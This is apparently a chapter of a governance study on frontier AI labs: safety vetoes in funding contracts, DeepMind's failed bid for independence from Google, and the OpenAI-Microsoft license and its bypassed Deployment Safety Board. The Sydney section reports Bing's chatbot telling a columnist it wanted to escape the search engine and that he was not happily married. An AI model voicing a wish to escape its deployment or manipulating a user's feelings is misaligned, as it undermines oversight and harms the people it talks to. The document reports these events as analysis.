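The results on early-stage projects fit the theory less well. In theory, the researchers' effort and the difficulty of writing a contract should matter most at that stage, yet financing firms tended to get more rights in early projects. Aghion suggests that the need for money took priority over the joint gain, perhaps because drug research needs heavy funding even at the start. Frontier AI also needs heavy funding from the start.

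If a cash shortage pushes control to the wrong party, the resulting alliances should also do worse. Lerner and Tsai (2000), in *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?*, found this in 200 biotechnology agreements from the same years. Agreements that gave the corporate partner most of the control when outside finance was scarce were significantly less successful than the others. The parties were also more likely to renegotiate them if markets improved.

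Aghion and Tirole's model may not capture what worries practitioners. *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2002) drew on detailed discussions with practitioners, who emphasized spillovers from an alliance to a firm's other activities more than the underinvestment central to the model. But the model's finding that cash buys control doesn't depend on underinvestment, and that finding matters most for a safety veto.

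### When the contested right is a veto over release

In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) describes ownership as a bundle of decision rights, each letting its holder choose from a set of permitted actions. A veto over release is one such right, and a contract could leave it with the laboratory even if the funder owned everything else.

In the innovation model, both sides want the research to succeed and disagree only about money. If the laboratory holds a veto, they may also disagree about whether to release the product at all, and the people a refusal would protect take no part in the bargaining. The laboratory might therefore sell its veto. Suppose a release would earn a product company $10 billion and do $15 billion of expected harm to outsiders. A laboratory that weighs each dollar of that harm at 20 cents would accept anything above $3 billion to allow the release. The company could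 pay this and still profit, so both sides would gain and the public would lose. The laboratory would have to weigh each dollar of harm at more than 67 cents before its price exceeded the company's $10 billion gain.

A nonprofit laboratory has no shareholders to press for such a sale. But the company could offer compute for the laboratory's next project instead of cash, and a nonprofit that believes in its research may find that just as tempting.

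Funders also have a reasonable objection to vetoes. Nobody can list in advance every danger that would justify a refusal, so a veto limited to "serious safety risks" is open to dispute in court, while an unlimited one lets the laboratory hold up a safe product to get better terms. Funders of biotechnology research similarly worry that researchers will spend the money on projects that interest them more. A funder of AI research could easily see six extra months of safety testing the same way.

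In *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, Lerner and Malmendier (2005) studied how funders protect themselves in 584 biotechnology agreements. When the parties could not name a leading product candidate, and so could not specify the research, the contract typically let the funder terminate without giving a reason and gave it broader rights to the results after termination than it would otherwise have had. Frontier AI research is at least as hard to specify. If a funder could end an agreement and keep a copy of the model's weights, it could respond to a laboratory's refusal to release the model by terminating the agreement and releasing the model itself.

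### How a funder can get around a veto

Even a laboratory that nobody can bribe may give in to a threat. Suppose it counts the $15 billion of harm in full, so the company can't afford to buy its consent. The company threatens to leave instead. The laboratory expects this to do $20 billion of damage, because its safety research would stop and a less careful rival might replace it. Giving in then seems less harmful than refusing.

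The company's threat to leave is credible only if it would be better off leaving. If it can replace the laboratory for $4 billion and then earn $10 billion from a comparable model, it gains $6 billion by leaving. If a replacement would cost $12 billion, it would lose $2 billion by leaving, so the threat is a bluff.

| Situation | Damage if the company leaves, as the laboratory sees it | Company's cost of replacing the laboratory | Result |
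|---|---|---|---|
| One funder, and a rival laboratory is ready | $20 billion | $4 billion | The laboratory gives in |
| The laboratory has other income and compute | $5 billion | $4 billion | The laboratory refuses, and the company goes to the rival |
| No rival has a comparable model | $20 billion | $12 billion | The laboratory refuses, and the company stays |

In the middle row, the laboratory keeps its principles, but the public is safer only if the rival is more careful or has a less dangerous model. The company may never need to state its threat. A laboratory that knows the consequences of a refusal may stop proposing refusals, and it would then look to outsiders as if the veto had never been needed.

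Withholding compute is probably the quickest form of pressure. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the US Federal Trade Commission, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, mostly as they stood in September 2024. It reported that the developers had to spend a large part of their partners' investments on the partners' cloud services. Some agreements also gave the cloud company exclusivity or a say in the developer's affairs. Switching providers could be technically difficult, because software written for one kind of AI chip doesn't necessarily work on another, and the cloud companies rented out the chips they designed but did not sell them. A developer in this position could run out of computing power before a court ruled on its veto, even if it eventually won.

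A funder can also hire away a laboratory's staff. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google did this with the startups Inflection, Adept and Character.AI respectively, hiring leading staff and licensing the technology without buying the startup. After such a deal, a laboratory might still hold a veto over its old models but have few people left who could build the next one.

Finally, a funder can switch to another partner or lose interest. Repligen's alliance with the drug company Eli Lilly divided control sensibly: Repligen managed development of the leading drug candidate, and Lilly managed marketing. The two extended the project in June 1995, but Lilly pulled out three months later, citing a change in its priorities. Repligen's rights were of little use once there was no project to control. The same weakness would have mattered for DeepMind, whose plan for independence involved an offer of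 funding from Google. A funder may also hold vetoes of its own, like Microsoft's approval rights at OpenAI.

### What would strengthen the laboratory

A laboratory with several licensees depends less on any one of them. If five firms each supply a fifth of its income, a licensee that leaves takes away 20% of that income, whereas a sole licensee could take away all of it. Having several licensees works best when the dispute is with one firm, for example over how it uses a model. If the laboratory refuses to release a model at all, all five may look for another supplier. The laboratory also has to keep exclusivity clauses out of its contracts, which is difficult if it needs money as badly as ALZA did.

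An endowment would provide income that doesn't depend on releases, but a laboratory that spent 5% of its endowment each year would need $200 billion to buy $10 billion of compute annually. The OpenAI nonprofit's stake in the business is worth about that much, according to an estimate cited at the *Musk v. Altman* trial. But shares in the company that sells the models are a poor endowment, because refusing a release could reduce their value. A reserve of $20 billion in other assets would pay for two years of the same compute. It couldn't keep a laboratory at the frontier indefinitely, but it would give the laboratory time to find another funder, much as ImmuLogic's share sale let that company negotiate without running out of money.

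A laboratory could protect itself from a sudden cutoff by owning its compute. It would still need electricity, repairs and eventually newer chips, so the protection would weaken. A cheaper substitute is a long lease that the supplier can't cancel because of a release decision. The contract could also make leaving expensive for the funder. In Lerner and Malmendier's model, what the funder pays depends on whether it terminates, which discourages it from terminating opportunistically. An AI laboratory could ask for a clause that gives it two more years of compute if its funder leaves after a veto. It would need bargaining power to get this clause, so it should ask before it becomes dependent on the funder.

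The parties can later renegotiate all of these terms, and a laboratory short of money may agree to give them up. If the law instead gives the laboratory a veto over releases, and bars it from waiving that veto or trading its approval for money or compute, a funder has less to gain from offering either. The funder can still leave, but it will face the same veto at other frontier laboratories if the law covers them all.

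Universities offer scientists a milder form of this protection. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) model academia as a commitment to let scientists, who have no funds of their own, choose their research strategy. Scientists value that control enough to accept lower pay. A laboratory with a secure veto might likewise attract careful researchers at lower salaries, although the savings would be small compared with its spending on compute. The drawback in their model is that scientists may use this freedom to do work of little economic value. Similarly, a laboratory with a veto that no one can bargain away could block a useful AI model out of excessive caution, and a funder with good evidence that the model was safe could not pay for its release.

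## What happened when DeepMind tried to leave Google's product business?

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, negotiated with its owner for about six years for a form of independence that would let it keep Google's money. It wanted its own board and a funder that couldn't overrule it. The talks ended in 2021 with DeepMind still wholly owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Much of what is known about the talks comes from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind that the magazine Colossus excerpted in March 2026.

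### A sale with conditions

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). By 2013 Hassabis was negotiating its sale, and accounts differ on how badly he needed to sell. Mallaby describes growing money problems and says Hassabis disliked fundraising. *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), an article in The Economist's sister magazine 1843, says DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. Either way, Google could offer far more compute than DeepMind could buy, and it bought the company for $600 million.

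Hassabis obtained conditions in return, including limits on military use and an ethics board. Hodson quotes an anonymous person familiar with the deal, who said the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that put DeepMind's core AGI technology under the board's control, "whenever it may be created". Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. The agreement gave the board strong control on paper, but only over a technology that didn't exist yet, so the board had no obvious say under it over the products Google was launching in the meantime.

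DeepMind invited outsiders to join a safety board so that its work would have independent judges. The board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, where Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. Within months, Musk had helped found OpenAI as a rival. The board never became a working body.

### From a shared board to a company without shareholders

DeepMind's founders then asked for a more formal structure. One design gave DeepMind a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. A majority took five votes, so each side needed at least two of the independents to win a dispute. If all three sided with DeepMind, Alphabet would lose six to three on a question about technology it was paying for. The design therefore depended on both sides accepting the same three outsiders, and the meeting at SpaceX had given them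 little reason to trust outsiders.

The next design went further and would have made DeepMind what its founders called a "global interest company", using an English legal form, the company limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shares, and its members promise a small sum toward its debts if it closes. Many charities and clubs use the form because nobody can buy control or collect dividends. For DeepMind, it would have removed the shareholder whose interests worried the founders. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson, gives the founders' reasoning that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

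The founders also prepared to threaten that, if Google refused, they would leave and set up independently with $5 billion, toward which Hoffman pledged $1 billion. The plan looks less secure given DeepMind's losses, which grew by roughly 30% a year, from £282 million in 2017 (Hodson) to £477 million, or about $660 million, in 2019 (The Verge). At the 2019 rate, $5 billion would have lasted seven and a half years, but if losses had kept growing at 30%, it would have run out in the fourth year. DeepMind would also have lost its main customer, since it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017. Because a company without shares cannot sell equity, the founders would have needed donors, lenders or customers to replace the money.

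Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, countered with a different split. DeepMind's applied work would move into Google, its research would become independent, and a technology license would connect the two. This is close to a textbook research spin-off. It also offered each side the part it cared about most, because Google wanted AI in its products and Hassabis wanted to do research.

By 2018 the terms included $15 billion in funding over ten years. That is $1.5 billion a year, more than twice what DeepMind lost in 2019, and it must have looked generous at the time. But if losses had kept growing at the same rate, they would have passed $1.5 billion in 2023, halfway through the agreement. Anthropic's compute commitments in 2026 were more than fifty times the full $15 billion. An independent DeepMind that wanted to stay at the frontier would have had to ask Google or someone else for more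 money within about five years, and could have lost the concessions it had already won.

Google did absorb some of DeepMind's applied work. In November 2018 it took over DeepMind Health, a division under Suleyman that was building an app to warn hospital doctors when patients deteriorated. Hodson found that the partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said the contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent. The division had a panel of independent reviewers, but one of them, Mike Bracken, had already quit over concerns that it was window-dressing. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, disagreed and argued that its members' freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than an ordinary board, but the panel evidently had no say in who owned the division.

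### Why Google kept the laboratory

The biggest obstacle was that AI became more valuable to Google during the negotiations. In 2014 DeepMind was a speculative research investment, and its losses were small for a company of Google's size. A few years later, Google's executives were saying that the company's future lay in AI, which was useful in search, advertising and nearly everything else Google sold. Under a license, Google would have had to negotiate for access to DeepMind's inventions with people who might refuse. Google told DeepMind that nonprofit status made no sense given how much money it had put in, The Verge reported, and that argument is hard to dispute from the shareholders' point of view.

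The founders' threat to leave was also weaker than the $5 billion made it look. Google owned DeepMind's intellectual property and had a legal hold over its staff, so people who left would have had to start again without their code. The founders also had a financial reason to stay. According to a source close to DeepMind, Alphabet had delayed by two years the date on which they could leave with everything they were owed from the sale, and Hodson estimated Hassabis's stock at around £100 million. Google already had a partial replacement for DeepMind in Google Brain, a second large AI group whose researchers could carry on if DeepMind's walked out. In terms of the bargaining model, DeepMind therefore needed Google more than Google needed DeepMind.

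DeepMind did have some leverage. Many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Hodson thought that Google would rather let them work at some distance from the company than see them join Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also earned Google admiring headlines, especially when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go. This leverage helped DeepMind keep its research agenda and its London base, but it wasn't enough to make Google give up ownership.

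In December 2019, Google co-founder Larry Page handed his job as Alphabet's chief executive to Pichai, who was already responsible for the products that needed DeepMind's work. Page had been sympathetic to DeepMind and was the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. Suleyman, who had pressed hardest for an ethics and safety board, left DeepMind for Google that same month. Any understanding that had depended on Page's sympathy or Suleyman's persistence now had to last without them, and nobody had yet put it in a binding contract.

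Distrust of outside directors remained a problem throughout. Every version of independence needed someone other than Google to make the final decision, and if DeepMind's managers made it, they would be supervising themselves. But outsiders who understood AI well enough to judge it often had AI interests of their own, as Musk did, while those without such interests would have depended on DeepMind's managers to explain what they were voting on. Alphabet would have been giving these outsiders power over one of its most valuable assets.

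DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee its future work. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures over the years and was proud to have "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". DeepMind did have autonomy at the time, but Alphabet could withdraw it.

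### Hassabis's case for influence from inside

Hassabis eventually concluded that he had been working on the wrong problem. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he has said, adding that he decided to put the energy from a "trustless negotiation" into building real trust. On this view, someone who runs the laboratory and has the chief executive's trust can do more for safety than a board.

There are good reasons to agree with Hassabis. A board sees a decision late and usually as management presents it, whereas the head of a laboratory can choose what to research, whom to hire and which tests to run long before anyone proposes a launch. Tasha McCauley's testimony about OpenAI's board supports this, since the board had formal power but doubted what its chief executive was telling it. Negotiating against one's own employer for six years also uses up goodwill. A governance structure can't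 anticipate everything, as the agreement about AGI showed.

But Hassabis reached this view after he had failed to get the structure, so he had reason to think well of what he was left with. Outsiders also can't easily check this kind of influence. If Google makes a decision Hassabis might have been expected to oppose, they can't tell whether he objected and lost, chose not to object, or changed his mind. Three later developments give some idea of how far his influence reached.

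### The merger with Google Brain

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google declared an internal "code red". Hassabis told Mallaby some months later that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep from falling behind.

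In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, a letter to staff, Hassabis (2023) wrote that building capable AI safely required "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simpler decision-making. Google DeepMind would work closely with Google's product divisions, a vice president of product would join his leadership team, and a new scientific board would oversee the direction of research. Hassabis promised to proceed responsibly but announced no new body with power over releases.

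The merger put Hassabis in charge of nearly all of Google's frontier research, after he had failed to get DeepMind out of the company. This gave him more influence over Google's AI than a seat on a nine-member board would have. But he had that influence because Google needed better products quickly, and he would have had trouble using it to slow them down. The merger also ended a weak form of the separation he once wanted, in which DeepMind did research while another part of Google built most of the products.

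### The Pentagon contract

Military use is the clearest test because Hassabis had taken a public position on it. In 2018 he, Google's Jeff Dean and DeepMind signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google's staff had protested that year against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. According to Fortune (2026), Google let the contract lapse and adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed that language in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote.

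In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly says that the models shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But a source cited in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* said that it gives Google no veto over what the government does. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own. Google defended the agreement, saying it was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified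 projects* (2026).

More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter against the deal, but this time Google did not back down. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Turner had campaigned inside the company for months and tried to enlist Dean. Turner says that he finally wrote to Hassabis, that Hassabis referred his proposal for a review body to two senior policy staff, and that nothing had come of it when Google signed the deal. Hassabis has maintained that DeepMind's principles haven't changed.

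However, internal review at Google can stop a project. In February the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm program*. But internal review did not stop a contract that covered Google's main models and that its competitors were also signing. Influence from inside seems to have worked where Google had little to lose by refusing.

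### Hassabis steps back

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Pichai and Hassabis said the change would let him concentrate on AGI and science while still advising on models and research. Google did not appoint a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory from California as a senior vice president.

Hassabis doesn't appear to have been forced out over safety. Two people familiar with his thinking said that nobody had forced him out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*). But one Google executive expected the change to speed up AI development. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that it drew the laboratory further into Google, and one called it a "small step, but gradually continuing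 the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. Around the same time, Google moved a 90-member responsibility team from DeepMind to the department that handles Google's lobbying, according to *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*.

This is the main weakness of relying on influence. Hassabis had built his influence over twelve years inside Google, and much of it depended on his running the laboratory. As chair he can still advise Pichai, who may well listen, but Kavukcuoglu has no duty to follow the advice. A board seat or a veto would have passed to a successor. Hassabis now sees a need for outside rules. In a 2026 essay he proposed a US standards body for frontier developers. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to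 30 days before release, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

Google did let one group leave that summer, with its support and funding. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* identifies Dean's new company as Discovery Loop. It is a public benefit corporation, and Dean said it might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had wanted much the same freedom, but Dean left with a few colleagues, while Google kept the Gemini models it sells and the organization that builds them.

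### Would an independent DeepMind have been safer?

The negotiation is good evidence that it is hard to get a company to split off a laboratory it already owns. DeepMind tried under favorable conditions. It had famous founders, loyal staff, a sympathizer at the top of Alphabet, a billionaire's pledge and an owner that could easily afford its losses, and it started negotiating years before AI was central to Google's business. A laboratory that asked today would be asking for the models behind an app with more than 950 million monthly users. One case can't prove that no company would ever agree, and a government could impose terms that an owner would refuse. But anyone proposing a split that relies on the owner's consent needs to explain why the next owner would behave differently.

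The negotiation doesn't show whether the split would have made AI safer, because the independent laboratory never existed. After 2021, Google dropped its weapons pledge, signed the Pentagon contract and drew DeepMind closer to its products. An independent board might have objected to all three, but under Pichai's plan the applied work would have belonged to Google. Unless the license restricted military use, Google could have signed the same contract with models based on DeepMind's research, without consulting the board. If DeepMind had refused to license a model, Google could have built its own at Brain, as it was partly doing anyway.

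Other companies' responses to the Pentagon are also inconclusive. OpenAI and xAI, neither of which had a parent like Google, signed similar agreements. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products, Nolan reports. Anthropic sells its models, so a lab can refuse without being separated from sales. Unlike DeepMind, it controlled its own contracts, which suggests that ownership mattered more here than whether research and products were in the same organization.

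Gemini 3.5 Pro missed several release dates in 2026, but the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed a failure to prioritize coding abilities, so Google's slower pace does not show that integration made it careful. Researchers have also complained of a shortage of chips, which Google's cloud business sells to rivals such as Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. An independent DeepMind would have had to compete with those customers for the same chips on a budget of $1.5 billion a year. It might have dropped out of the frontier race and become a smaller, more careful laboratory with little effect on what anyone released. Or it might have found a second backer and raced as hard as OpenAI did, adding one more frontier developer with no obvious gain in safety.

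## Did licensing let OpenAI control how Microsoft used its models?

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft is the fullest trial so far of a nonprofit-controlled laboratory licensing its models to a product company. OpenAI entered it with its own board and ownership of its models, neither of which DeepMind ever got from Google. OpenAI's control over how Microsoft used the models rested mainly on a clause that kept AGI out of the license and on a joint board that reviewed models before release. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public without that board's approval, and by April 2026 the two companies had negotiated the clause away.

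### A license instead of a product

By 2019 OpenAI wanted more compute than donations could buy. Microsoft and other backers were willing to invest billions but not donate them, so OpenAI created a for-profit arm whose investors could earn a share of future profits up to a cap. According to Fortune (2025), these investors had no vote on management decisions, and the nonprofit's board kept control. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reports that Microsoft received a significant minority stake and the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not used. The first group of investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI did not disclose Microsoft's cap.

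OpenAI's reason for licensing was close to the argument for separating research from deployment. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus." It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse if a license went against its mission. If the contract matched his description, OpenAI could withhold any new model from Microsoft, but the companies kept the exact terms confidential.

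OpenAI also had some bargaining power. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in a June 2019 memo to Microsoft's board that Google had pulled ahead in AI and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He said building a program without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". GeekWire, reporting on Scott's testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial, adds that OpenAI had recently moved its computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud service to Google. OpenAI could apparently take its business elsewhere, which may explain why Microsoft accepted a license that OpenAI could refuse to extend.

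The arrangement soon stopped being a pure separation of research from deployment, because OpenAI began selling access to its models and then subscriptions to ChatGPT, often to the same customers Microsoft wanted. The companies also paid each other part of their AI revenue. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's product sales was 20%. If a safety delay cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales, Microsoft would lose $200 million of that, plus whatever it lost on its own products, and OpenAI would lose $800 million. So OpenAI had commercial interests of its own rather than being a disinterested check on Microsoft, and some of what went wrong can't be blamed on licensing.

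### The AGI clause, from 2019 to 2026

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Elon Musk, OpenAI's biggest early donor, had worried about a single company owning the intellectual property for AGI, and the clause addressed that worry. It was less useful for safety, because it did nothing about dangerous models that fell short of AGI. For instance, the hacking abilities that led OpenAI to slow the release of Astra in August 2026 would not have been enough to trigger it.

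The clause also needed a definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which could easily be disputed in court. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared that it would declare AGI early, based on one impressive model, to get out of the deal (Fortune (2025)). The companies' 2023 agreement used a financial test instead, according to documents that The Information reported on and Willison quotes. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profit is a poor measure of danger, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might earn very little, and a fairly harmless office assistant might earn enough to pass the test. Under this definition,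 Microsoft would also lose its rights only after the technology could repay it in full.

In October 2025, the companies rewrote the terms as part of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would now cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

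Microsoft's research rights covered models "intended for internal deployment or research only", so keeping a model inside OpenAI did not clearly keep it from Microsoft. Rights to intellectual property do not necessarily include permission to launch a product, and the companies did not publish what Microsoft could do with an internal model or how soon OpenAI had to hand one over. But a laboratory that wants to withhold its most dangerous work would presumably start with models it had decided not to sell, and these terms gave Microsoft a claim to such models for up to five years. OpenAI did get one limit on what Microsoft could build. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, the resulting models had to stay under a compute ceiling. That ceiling was well above what developers used for the leading models of the time, so it restrained future projects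 more than current ones.

The two companies confirmed in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed, but two months later they dropped the AGI clause. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both take that phrase to mean the end of the clause, and GeekWire also reports that the companies removed it.

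| Terms | What OpenAI could withhold from Microsoft | What it could not withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, as OpenAI described them | Any technology it chose not to license, and AGI | Whatever it had already licensed |
| 2023, as The Information reported them | AGI, once OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion | Unclear, because the contract is confidential |
| October 2025 | Consumer hardware; research methods and internal-only models once the panel verified AGI or 2030 ended | Models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI |
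| April 2026 | Models and products after 2032 | Models and products through 2032, whatever they can do |

The companies did not mention the research rights in April, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has a claim to internal models. It is also unclear when OpenAI gave up the general option to refuse that Brockman described. Nobody announced that the option had ended, but Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models through 2032 is hard to reconcile with it.

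### A safety board that Microsoft bypassed

The license determined what OpenAI technology Microsoft could have, and a separate body, the Deployment Safety Board, was meant to decide when a model was ready for use. Microsoft described the board, which it and OpenAI had set up in 2021, in a paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and any model that crossed one had to be reviewed before its first release or its use in another product. Staff documented in detail the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them, and included results from outside testers where appropriate. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately. It told the British government that the board had reviewed GPT-4, among other models.

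But members of the public had used GPT-4 before the joint board approved it. The fullest account is an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes their findings. In late 2022, Microsoft tested the model in India through its search engine, Bing, on users who did not know what they were talking to. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's approval.

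Accounts of who knew about the test are hard to reconcile. Someone at OpenAI advised against the plan and so must have known of it, yet Madhyamam writes that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. Tasha McCauley, a director of the nonprofit, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, lists Altman's silence among the reasons the directors came to distrust him, which makes sense only if he knew about the test. Microsoft's spokesperson Frank Shaw at first denied to The New York Times that the India tests had involved GPT-4. Madhyamam reports that the company confirmed GPT-4's use after The New Yorker's article appeared.

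The direct harm was probably small. GPT-4 was weak by the standards of 2026, OpenAI released it to the public within months, and no one has reported an injury or a crime from the test. The breach of procedure was serious, because the board existed to prevent the use of new models in products before anyone had finished checking them. Microsoft seems to have faced no consequences. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, so OpenAI's managers had a strong reason to avoid a quarrel over a finished test. If a licensee did the same with a model that could break into computer networks, a review afterwards would be of little use.

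OpenAI's only quick remedy when Microsoft ignored its advice was to complain. It couldn't easily cut Bing off, because Microsoft owned the data centers and had a license to the technology.

The board also depended on OpenAI's honesty. Hagey reports that in the winter of 2022, Altman told the nonprofit's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later found that it had approved only one. OpenAI's chief executive, not Microsoft, had given the directors a false account of a safety review. Mira Murati described a similar incident under oath, involving a later model. Licensing did not cause that failure, which could have happened just as easily in a company with no licensee.

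### Sydney

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft launched a new Bing with a chatbot based on GPT-4, at first for a limited number of users. Within days, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) describes Microsoft and OpenAI hurrying to reassure the public.

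Microsoft had already had some warning from a user in India, who complained in November 2022 about hostile replies from a chatbot called Sydney. Microsoft confirmed that this chatbot was a precursor of the new Bing (Fortune (2023)). Nobody has established that the hostile replies came from GPT-4. They may have come from an older model, since Microsoft told Semafor that its chatbot tests in India began in late 2020 with "earlier models".

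The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI told Microsoft to move slowly because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Microsoft launched anyway. Within a few months, Microsoft had twice gone ahead after OpenAI advised it to hold back. But OpenAI had weakened its own advice by releasing ChatGPT to the public two months before the Bing launch, which would have made it awkward to insist that its partner wait.

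How much of OpenAI's safety work reached Bing Chat is only partly documented. Microsoft told the British government that the two companies had tested the model together by trying to make it misbehave, and that its own experts then did several rounds of similar testing on Bing Chat. Microsoft also added content filters, hidden instructions to guide the model's behavior, and limits on conversation length, since the chatbot tended to drift in long conversations. Press accounts conflict on whether Bing's version had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI relied heavily on this training to make ChatGPT polite. If Microsoft started from an earlier version of GPT-4 and did its own training, as some of these accounts suggest, much of that work never reached Bing's users.

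Microsoft argued that it could not have found these problems without the public. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," its vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios that month. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him as an example of companies finding a product's flaws by letting consumers use it, a practice it opposes. Mehdi's argument is reasonable for Sydney, which upset people but did little lasting damage, and which Microsoft improved quickly once it saw the transcripts. It is much weaker for a model whose first serious failure could be a cyberattack.

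### The board fires Altman, and loses

The nonprofit's board had one power that did not depend on Microsoft's cooperation, which was to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. McCauley testified at the trial that the directors had "buckets of concerns", including lies and resistance to oversight, Piedmont Exedra reported. They had also been surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

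Altman returned within days. The directors could not persuade OpenAI's executives and employees that he had to go, and McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling staff to say there had been "an evil coup". According to Tech Policy Press, nearly all the employees at one point seemed ready to quit and join Microsoft, where Altman would lead a new research team. McCauley and another independent director resigned after his return.

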